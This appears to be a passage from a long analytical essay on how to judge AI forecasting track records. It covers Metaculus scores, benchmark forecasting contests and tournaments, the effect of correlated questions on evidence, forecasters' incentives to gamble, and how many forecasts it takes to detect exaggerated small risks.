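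Metaculus reviewed its resolved AI questions after a critic described its yes/no forecasts as "near chance". The critic's figure, a Brier score of 0.237, came from a small subset of the questions. On all 64, the community forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent predictions, scored 0.207. Metaculus also publishes a second forecast that gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100% to correct for excessive caution.

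| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects to score worse than 0.207 on any question with a probability between 30% and 70%, because the expected score at probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$. Metaculus simulated the scores that perfect calibration would give by treating the community's average probability on each of the 64 questions as exactly right and drawing yes or no at random. Nearly a quarter of the simulations scored worse than 0.207, so the real record is compatible with perfect calibration.

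The simulation can't show that the forecasters knew much. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25, and the same simulation would predict exactly that score. The evidence of knowledge is the gap between 0.207 and 0.25, but 0.25 is easy to beat. If about 29% of the 64 questions had resolved "yes", a person who knew only that share could have answered 29% every time and scored 0.206. The simulation also assumes that the questions are independent, which a later section discusses.

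The scores also depend on when people forecast. Metaculus averages the score over the whole life of a question, so a forecast that stands for two months counts twice as much as one that stands for a month. Suppose the community gives a new model a 30% chance of appearing for nine months, then 90% for the three months after a company announces it. If the model appears, the question's Brier score is 0.37, compared with 0.49 if the forecast had stayed at 30%. So part of any such score reflects how quickly people react to news.

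The forecasts did better relative to the baseline on numerical questions, where the baseline spreads the probability evenly over the allowed range. Metaculus rescaled each range to run from 0 to 1, which makes the CRPS comparable with a Brier score. The community's CRPS was 44% below its baseline, compared with 17% for its Brier score. Metaculus estimates that luck would produce a CRPS as bad as the baseline less than 0.1% of the time.

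On these questions, the community median scored better than the weighted forecast under both main scoring rules. Its lead was slight under the CRPS, and Metaculus considers those results roughly level. The logarithmic score separated the two forecasts more, at 0.969 for the community median and 0.842 for the weighted forecast. A commenter first thought that the logarithmic score favoured the weighted forecast, but corrected the remark because Metaculus' track-record page reverses the sign of that score, so higher is better.

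Metaculus attributed the difference to overconfidence. On the numerical questions where it scored worst, the community was already too confident, and making its forecast more extreme increased the overconfidence. The CRPS penalizes this less than the logarithmic score does, because the CRPS has a maximum of 1 here and the logarithmic score is unbounded. The same adjustment, which corrects for too much caution, seems to have helped on the yes/no questions, where the weighted forecast has the better Brier score.

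Questions with early deadlines are scored first, so the resolved questions are not a random sample of those asked. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, some for more than six years ahead, and only 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Metaculus also warns that a good record across funding, legislation, hardware and capabilities doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

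### Two years of benchmark forecasts

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had created the mathematics benchmark MATH, paid for a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Contestants gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks every June from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. The contestants had forecast 12.7% on MATH, and the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, they had forecast 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. Both results were far out in the upper tail of the contestants' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower on classifying deliberately altered images, but those two results fell within the plausible part of their distributions.

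This was a test of whole distributions, and two bad misses out of four is a poor result. The MATH miss also depended on a single day, because the 50.3% result appeared on the date the question resolved. The previous record was only about 7%, so the 12.7% forecast would have been too high if the announcement had come a day later.

Hypermind's website may have contributed, because it limited how widely entrants could spread their probability. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought a wider spread might have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but was fairly sure it wouldn't have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt had also bought a forecast from Samotsvety, the team whose calibration Alexander cites, and its members could use any distribution they liked. They gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of scoring above 50.3% by 2026, and it reached that score in 2022. This miss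 illustrates why Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a record of good calibration carries over to new subjects, though one miss doesn't refute such a record.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result of 86.4% at the 66th. He ranked the Metaculus community slightly ahead of himself. Hypermind's contestants again put MMLU far too low, even though they could have read his forecasts first. Both results fell near the middle of his distributions, as a calibrated forecaster would hope, but they would also have done so for anyone with a wide enough distribution.

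He also wanted to compare forecasts from a large 2022 tournament, but they were for scores in 2024, which was still in the future. He therefore used the latest Metaculus forecast in place of the outcome. It gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Each group's own forecast implied only a 5% chance, so both looked too cautious, the superforecasters more so. This test measured them against other people's forecasts rather than results, but the results later supported the same conclusion.

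### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

This tournament produced the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, and by mid-2025 could score 38 of the 172 questions, which covered energy technology, weapons and AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the individual outcomes and compares average accuracy between groups. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Members of the public were far less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

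The results look different for the AI questions alone. These are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
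| Average logarithmic score | 1.55 | 2.60 | |

A low probability for the actual outcome isn't always a mistake when a question has many possible answers. Someone who divides her probability evenly over ten ranges of scores will give 10% to whichever range comes up. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because both answered the same questions. The experts did better on all four, and multiplying the ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to one in their favour. That would be strong evidence if the four outcomes were independent, but a single improvement in language models could have caused them all.

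On the olympiad, the experts' forecast of 8.6% was almost the same as Christiano's 8%, and their logarithmic penalties are 2.45 and 2.53. The superforecasters' penalty is 3.77, about twice Yudkowsky's 1.83. Scored as a simple yes/no forecast, the superforecasters' 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but tied with them over all 38 questions, because they did worse on other topics. They expected green hydrogen to cost \$3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected \$4.50, and the actual cost was \$7.50. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In all of these cases the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did.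 Perhaps the experts understood AI better, or perhaps they were more optimistic about technology in general and AI was a field where optimistic forecasts turned out to be more accurate. The tournament's results so far don't show which explanation is right.

The typical participant, whether expert or superforecaster, also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have predicted MATH scores very poorly, so the overall result reflects the mix of questions more than it reflects AI. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend method.

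Hickman had suggested judging people's extinction forecasts by their accuracy on shorter-run questions. The institute tried this with 38 resolved questions and found correlations close to zero between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks. Short-run accuracy might still matter for long-run forecasts, but these results don't show whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about extinction.

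### A survey for 2025

The forecasters in the next study expected much faster progress in AI. Epoch AI and two partner organisations analysed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their median forecasts on five benchmarks compare with the results as follows.

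| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

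The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which came out around the time of the survey, so some respondents based their forecasts on lower scores.

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the medians missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. Unlike most participants in the tournament, the people in this survey clearly did better than a forecast of no change. Their success is a difficulty for Masrani, because higher scores depended on methods that researchers had not yet found. Many of the forecasters only continued a trend, as he might reply, but they were still forecasting discoveries when they did so.

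Distance from a median is a limited test because it ignores how confident each respondent was. A median of 40% for FrontierMath would score the same whether every respondent had said 40% or half had said 10% and half 70%. The distance can also change if the recorded result is corrected. Epoch AI first put the OSWorld result at 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the error from about 6 points to almost 13.

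The 20-point miss on Cybench arose partly because respondents were forecasting what companies would announce as well as what the models could do. Many thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test, because such scores would attract scrutiny.

The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed the category. Three questions are too few to judge calibration, but the result contrasts with the benchmark medians. So does the forecast for the combined annualised revenue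 of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was \$16 billion when the result was \$30.4 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. As in the tournament, a year or so of results gave little evidence about whose long-term view was better.

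### Intervals that cannot all be right

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found evidence of overconfidence without waiting for any outcomes. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), he invited readers to answer 30 forecasting questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For quantities, he asked for intervals that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of the participants in a major programming contest the best AI would beat, and a reader with no idea could have answered "between 0% and 100%".

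Most readers gave narrow ranges instead, and they disagreed about where to put them. Carlini (2025) points out in *AI forecasting retrospective* that no more than half of these ranges can contain the answer, whatever happens. Suppose half of the readers say 50–70% and the other half say 80–95%. No result lies in both ranges, so coverage on that question can't exceed 50%, though every reader claimed 90% confidence.

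Low coverage on a single question would be weak evidence of overconfidence, since the same event may surprise even calibrated forecasters all at once. But Carlini reports the same overconfidence on every question. If the readers' intervals conflict this badly throughout, the group could not reach 90% coverage under any outcome. Van Fraassen objected to this kind of impossible calibration, but here it applies to the group. Each reader's own answers may be coherent, and some readers may still turn out to be calibrated. Carlini had not yet graded the answers when he wrote, so his result concerns only what coverage was possible.

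### The expert panel and Todd's review

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated how quickly AI would improve on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems that changes every quarter. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Scores on later problem sets could be lower, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

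On 24 October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He gives 53% as the best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2025 but doesn't name the problem set, so his figure may not be comparable with the institute's 33%. Both figures are above the experts' 14% and Todd's own forecast of 23% for the end of 2026, so both forecasts were too low whichever figure is used, though the size of the miss differs.

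Todd made five numerical forecasts that he now compares with results.

| Quantity | Todd's median | Latest value he reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | about 4% expected by most forecasters | 5.7% |
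| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | \$225 billion | possibly below his median |

The 80% time horizon requires success four times in five instead of half the time. For work tasks, the table gives the typical forecast because Todd reports only that the result was inside his interval. Todd counts the last three results as inside his intervals and the first two as misses, where he predicted much slower progress than occurred.

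Whether three hits out of five is a good score depends on the confidence level Todd intended for his intervals. If they were 50% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three hits, so Todd did fine. If they were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would expect four hits but would get three or fewer about a quarter of the time. With 90% intervals, three or fewer would happen only 8% of the time, and Todd's record would start to look overconfident. Todd calls each range his interval without giving a level. The panel's published AGI forecasts used quartiles, and the range between the lower and upper quartiles is a 50% interval. If Todd's intervals did the same, his coverage is about what it should be, even though both misses were on the same side.

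Two of his three hits are also provisional, because the time horizon and revenue forecasts are for the end of 2026. A review before the deadline tends to find more forecasts that were too low than too high. The record score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast of 32% is wrong as soon as a system scores far enough above it, while a forecast that is too high can't be shown to be wrong until the deadline passes. Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months may therefore be slightly exaggerated, but the timing of the review can't explain misses as large as 32% against 94%.

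Other groups also tended to expect milestones later than they arrived. Most expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of \$90 billion by the end of the year, but it was already \$100 billion in July. Todd thinks company leaders were the main group to expect milestones too early, and only by a little. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP yet.

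These are again distances from medians, and a median doesn't show how widely a panel's forecasts vary. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts was disagreement between experts, and the other half was each expert's own uncertainty. Some experts may therefore have been nearly right even when the median missed badly.

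Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also had not understood how benchmark scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

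### A Millennium Prize problem

The hardest forecast to resolve so far concerns the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved one of them, which asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Todd wrote on 24 October that AI "seems to have" solved it, but that nobody had yet formally validated the result and that doing so could take several years.

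If the proof is correct, it came much sooner than most forecasters expected. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. He had given a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance by 2040, but that question also counts an AI that "substantially assists" in a solution. Another question, related to Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), is when an AI "operating independently" will settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published after peer review.

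The same proof could therefore resolve the panel's question "yes" and leave the Metaculus question open if OpenAI's mathematicians guided the system at important points. Even if the system produced a correct proof entirely on its own, the Metaculus question could not resolve "yes" until the proof was published.

Todd's score could depend on which date his question uses, even with the same proof and the same credence. Suppose mathematicians accept the proof in 2029. If the question uses the date the AI found the proof, the answer is yes, and his 7% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.865. If it uses the date mathematicians accepted the proof, and they accept no other AI solution before 2028, the answer is no and he scores 0.005.

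Todd already calls his estimate "woefully off". That is premature while the proof awaits validation, and it would be harsh for a single forecast even afterwards, since about one in fourteen events given a 7% chance should happen. The survey's median of 2054 is even harder to score, because it doesn't show how much probability the researchers gave to the first two years. A valid proof in 2026 would be very early by that median, but a forecaster who had given those two years 10% would deserve a better score than one who had given them 0.1%, even if both had named 2054.

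## How much a short, correlated record can prove

A forecaster who expected language models to improve slowly after 2022 was likely to be wrong about all four of MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad. Her four bad scores might come from a single mistaken belief about the pace of progress. A colleague who expected fast progress would have four good scores, also because of a single belief. Evaluators who treat the four questions as independent evidence will overestimate how much they know about both forecasters.

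### Counting questions that fail together

The effective sample size of a set of questions is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. Suppose a forecaster's errors (outcome minus stated probability) on $n$ questions all have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. The variance of her average error is then

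$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

because $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent questions would give a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$.

| Questions | Effective number, $\rho = 0.1$ | Effective number, $\rho = 0.3$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 64 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

Metaculus' 64 yes/no questions about AI would count as about 9 independent questions if their average correlation, $\rho$, were 0.1, and as about 3 if it were 0.3. Adding more questions with the same average correlation soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent questions cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

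It's hard to know what $\rho$ is for AI milestones, because a record that covers one period contains only one pace of progress and can't show how differently the questions would have come out at another. But fairly modest assumptions give a substantial correlation. The forecaster with fifty milestones for 2030 expects half of them to come true if progress is fast and a tenth if it is slow. Her credence in each milestone is 30%, and the uncertain pace alone gives each pair a correlation of $0.2^2/(0.3 \times 0.7)$, or 0.19, so her fifty questions count as about five independent ones.

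Correlation of this size can change the conclusion drawn from a calibration table. In the invented record of 100 forecasts, only the 90% row looked clearly wrong, because its observed frequency of 65% was outside the 77–100% range expected if the events were independent. A correlation of 0.1 widens the range to 67–100%, and 65% is still just outside it. A correlation of 0.3 widens it to 55–100%, which includes 65%, so the row is then little evidence of overconfidence.

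Metaculus' simulation of perfect calibration has the same weakness, because it drew the outcomes independently. Correlated draws would spread the simulated scores more widely, so the real score of 0.207 would be easier to reconcile with both perfect calibration and rather poor calibration.

The formula may understate how much Brier scores can prove, though. A burst of progress makes more milestones happen, which worsens the scores of forecasts below 50% but improves the scores of those above 50%, so the effects partly cancel in an average. Metaculus' questions also covered funding, legislation and hardware, so they are probably less correlated on average than a set of questions only about benchmarks.

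### Three benchmarks and one pace of progress

The benchmark results from the 2022 tournament show how much assuming independence matters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave the results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

If the results are independent, each group's probability for all three together is the product of its separate probabilities. That is 2.3% for the experts and 0.13% for the superforecasters, so the outcomes favour the experts by about 17 to 1. If the results are as dependent as possible, the least likely one happens only when the other two do, so its probability is the probability of all three. That is 21.4% for the experts and 7.2% for the superforecasters, which favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. Someone who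 initially thought each group equally likely to be the better forecaster would end up giving the experts a 94% chance if the results are independent and 75% if they are as dependent as possible.

Neither calculation uses a joint forecast that anybody made, because the tournament published figures only for individual benchmarks. If the experts had regarded the results as independent and the superforecasters had regarded them as fully dependent, the same outcomes would favour the *superforecasters* by 3 to 1. There is no particular reason to think the groups differed in this way, but the separate probabilities can't rule it out.

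Strong dependence fits AI progress much better than independence. All three benchmarks are written tests, and a better general-purpose language model tends to score higher on all of them. In Steinhardt's contest, the forecasts missed badly on both language benchmarks but not on the image and video ones. So the dependence seems to be strong within a type of model and weaker across AI as a whole.

The forecast errors are only partly correlated. If one shared error explained them all, the forecasts would all miss in the same direction, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports median forecasts that were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-Bench Verified. A correlation of 0.5 is a rough compromise, and it makes the three results equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. The geometric mean of their likelihood ratios is 2.6, and $2.6^{1.5}$ is about 4. A ratio of 4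 to 1 is still useful evidence, but it is much weaker than the 17 to 1 that three independent results would give.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Taken alone, a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, and a "no" would favour the superforecasters by about 1.1 to 1. But these forecasts also date from 2022, so a "yes" would partly repeat what we have already learned from the benchmarks about the pace of progress. Multiplying 9 by 17 would count that evidence twice.

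### Whether repeated underestimates show a faulty method

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a forecasting anomaly, where techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail. He says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. He also reports that some experts don't think AI forecasting has a problem.

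Correlation offers some support for those experts. If most AI questions depend on one pace of progress, even an excellent forecaster will sometimes be wrong about nearly all of them at once. Thirty underestimates in a year of unexpectedly fast progress may be little stronger as evidence than one. A calibrated forecaster with an even chance each year of being too low overall will be too low five years in a row about 3% of the time. But people who watched twenty unrelated fields for such runs in either direction would have about a 72% chance of finding at least one. People who notice AI because forecasters keep missing it should allow for this. This concern is weaker for those who were already following AI forecasts, as many of the writers in this dispute were.

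However, correlation between questions in one year doesn't explain why errors continue in the same direction after forecasters have seen the results. A forecaster who learns that progress was faster than she expected can raise her next forecast, and Dawid's theorem relies on such feedback. Testing for a faulty method therefore means counting the rounds of forecasting in which people could correct themselves, rather than the questions they missed. All the tournament's misses on AI come from a single round. Hypermind's contestants, by contrast, forecast far too low a score on MMLU in 2021 and again in 2022, after they could have learned from the first result.

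Forecasters in other fields have repeated the same error for years despite regular feedback. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes yearly projections that solar power's growth would level off, though it continued at the same rate. The United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline in countries with falling birth rates would slow. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons, and the essay cites their forecast as another case of expecting a trend to flatten too soon. These cases come from a list of failures, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail, and the essay also mentions the airspeed record, which did level off at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. Still, the failures make it plausible that a whole profession could keep making one mistake.

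Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suggests a possible source of the mistake. People who forecast short-term events learn that things usually change more slowly than they expect. Expecting slow change works well on most questions that resolve within months, which supply most of their feedback. It may work badly over several years, especially in a fast-changing field, and long-term questions resolve too slowly for forecasters to unlearn the habit.

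The evidence seems to favour the explanation that the forecasting method is faulty, at least for superforecasters predicting what AI systems can do. They have kept underestimating these capabilities through several rounds, sometimes by a very large margin. But saying that this happens "every year" is too strong for forecasters in general, because respondents to the survey Epoch AI analysed did fairly well on most of the 2025 benchmarks. The 5% forecast is weak evidence by itself, since one in twenty events forecast at 5% should happen and mathematicians still have to validate the proof.

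A correlated record also makes good forecasters look better than the evidence warrants. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, including that chatbots would lead to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about $5\times10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Nardo attributes such successes largely to people taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Several of the correct forecasts may follow from that one good decision, so they shouldn't all count separately. The scenario's political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Nardo expects politics and the economy to have more influence on AI from now on. If so, a good record on capabilities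 may be less useful than it looks.

### Why a gambler can top the ranking

Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says that someone would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months. Of the superforecasters and the experts, the more optimistic group was more accurate, as one would expect after any period of fast progress. A slow period could have reversed their order even if everyone's judgement had stayed the same.

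Paleka and colleagues explain how a forecaster who wants to come first can exploit this. In their example, a forecaster answers questions in September 2024 about events in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates the probability of each event under each winner and averages the two. A forecaster who wants to come first can instead pick a winner, answer every question as though that candidate had won, and have roughly an even chance of an excellent score.

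Forecasters face a similar choice with the fifty milestones for 2030. Suppose one honestly reports 30% for every milestone, a second assumes fast progress and reports 50%, and a third assumes slow progress and reports 10%. Their expected Brier scores are as follows.

| Forecast for every milestone | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
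| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but comes second in both cases. Even allowing for luck on individual milestones, she finishes alone in first only about one time in thirty.

A contestant can also gain by making predictions that few others make. The winner of the 2022 contest said he had estimated his chance of winning by dividing the probability that his predictions were accurate by the number of competitors with similar predictions. If most entrants in an AI contest predict slow progress, someone who thinks fast progress is less likely than slow progress may still have a better chance of winning by predicting it, because fewer people would share the win.

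This can distort a ranking even when nobody gambles deliberately. When an evaluator compares many language models, each with its own bias, the top model is likely to be one whose bias happened to suit the period, so its score overstates its ability. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse. They aren't sure that current models gamble consistently, because the models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent with each other.

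Asking more questions about the same period doesn't help much, because one large event can affect almost all of them. Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring forecasters over several separate periods, with the forecasts for each period made on a different date. If the pace were drawn independently for each period, the honest forecaster in the table would come first about half the time after two periods and nearly 90% of the time after ten. Human forecasters might need decades to build such a record.

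AI forecasters could in principle build a long record in an afternoon by answering questions about past years using only information from before each forecast date. In practice, later information gets in. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan", restricting results to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became famous only with the pandemic. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. One data set of already settled questions included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have been settled before 2036 only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of that data set had this defect. A model may also find and copy old human forecasts, which would make its record partly a duplicate of theirs.

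### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerated risk

Rare events make a short record even less informative. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a habit of exaggerating small risks is "empirically undetectable". In it, the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

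G's floor is $\varepsilon = 0.01$. She differs from F on only 1% of events, and by less than a percentage point. The floor worsens her expected Brier score, averaged over all events, by $\varepsilon^3/3$, about 0.0000003, and her expected logarithmic score by about $\varepsilon^2/4$, or 0.000025.

The numbers are huge because Narayanan and Kapoor give F and G different events. Each forecaster's score then depends on the luck of her own events, and the effect of luck is much larger than the tiny gap between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor take the variance of a single score to be about 0.1 under both rules and work only in orders of magnitude. The exact variances are 0.039 for the Brier score and 0.25 for the logarithmic score. With these variances and the margin that a 95% chance requires, the numbers become about two trillion for the Brier score and two billion for the logarithmic score. Their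 Brier figure is therefore about right for their set-up, but their logarithmic figure is about twenty times too low.

But a fair comparison would give both forecasters the same events. Their scores are then identical on the 99% of events where they agree, and only the luck on the remaining 1% matters. The variance of the difference between their scores is about $\varepsilon^4/3$ per event for the Brier score and $\varepsilon^2/4$ for the logarithmic score. The number of events needed is $1.645^2$ times this variance, divided by the square of the expected gap:

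$$N_{\text{Brier}} \approx 2.7 \times \frac{\varepsilon^4/3}{(\varepsilon^3/3)^2} = \frac{8.1}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{log}} \approx 2.7 \times \frac{\varepsilon^2/4}{(\varepsilon^2/4)^2} = \frac{10.8}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

| Set-up | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different events, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, recomputed | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
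| Same events | 110,000 | 80,000 |

The bottom row is approximate because the result depends on very few occurrences. Of 100,000 events, about 1,000 would have a true probability below 1%, and about five of those would happen, whereas G's forecasts implied ten. The other 99,000 don't affect the result, so an evaluator who asked only about events with a true probability below 1% would need only roughly 1,000 questions.

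Larger exaggerations are easier to expose. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who says 1% when the right figure is one in a million. Suppose that F gives one in a million to each of 300 independent events, G gives each of them 1%, and none happens. That outcome had only a 5% chance under G's forecasts and was almost certain under F's, so it was about 20 times as likely under F's. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the logarithmic score penalises the opposite mistake more heavily. If the events happen 1% of the time, a forecaster who says one in a million will on average score about 25 points less than an accurate rival over 300 questions, compared with about 3 points less for G's mistake.

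Their practical warning about track records still holds, because real forecasters don't know true probabilities. If F were off by two percentage points on ordinary events, her Brier score would rise by 0.0004, about 1,200 times the penalty G gets from her floor. G would then probably have the better overall record while still exaggerating every small risk, so an evaluator who cares about small risks has to score them separately. Talk of true probabilities also assumes that there are chances or long-run frequencies. Someone who thinks there are only credences could instead suppose that events F calls 0.1% likely happen one time in a thousand, but would still need many such events to check this.

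Extinction happens at most once, so it can't supply an observed frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In the preface, they say that nobody can feasibly build useful quantitative models of existential risk from AI, but that this problem doesn't extend to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and considers its forecasts of AI progress extremely valuable.

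An evaluator might try smaller AI disasters instead, but these are probably correlated too. Suppose G thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI is dangerous enough to give each of 300 possible disasters a 10% chance of happening, and that otherwise none will happen. She still gives each disaster a 1% chance, and the correlation between any two is only about 0.09. But she also thinks it 90% likely that none will happen. If none does, the outcome favours F by about 1.1 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 if the disasters were independent.

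## How to score milestones that are still undecided

Most forecasts of AGI concern dates that are years away, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score forecasts of it. To judge these forecasts now, an evaluator needs a substitute for the outcome. He can check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other, watch how she revises them, compare them with other people's, see which bets she accepts, or test her on a game he can repeat many times. A forecaster could do well on any of these tests and still be badly wrong about AI.

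### Answers that contradict each other

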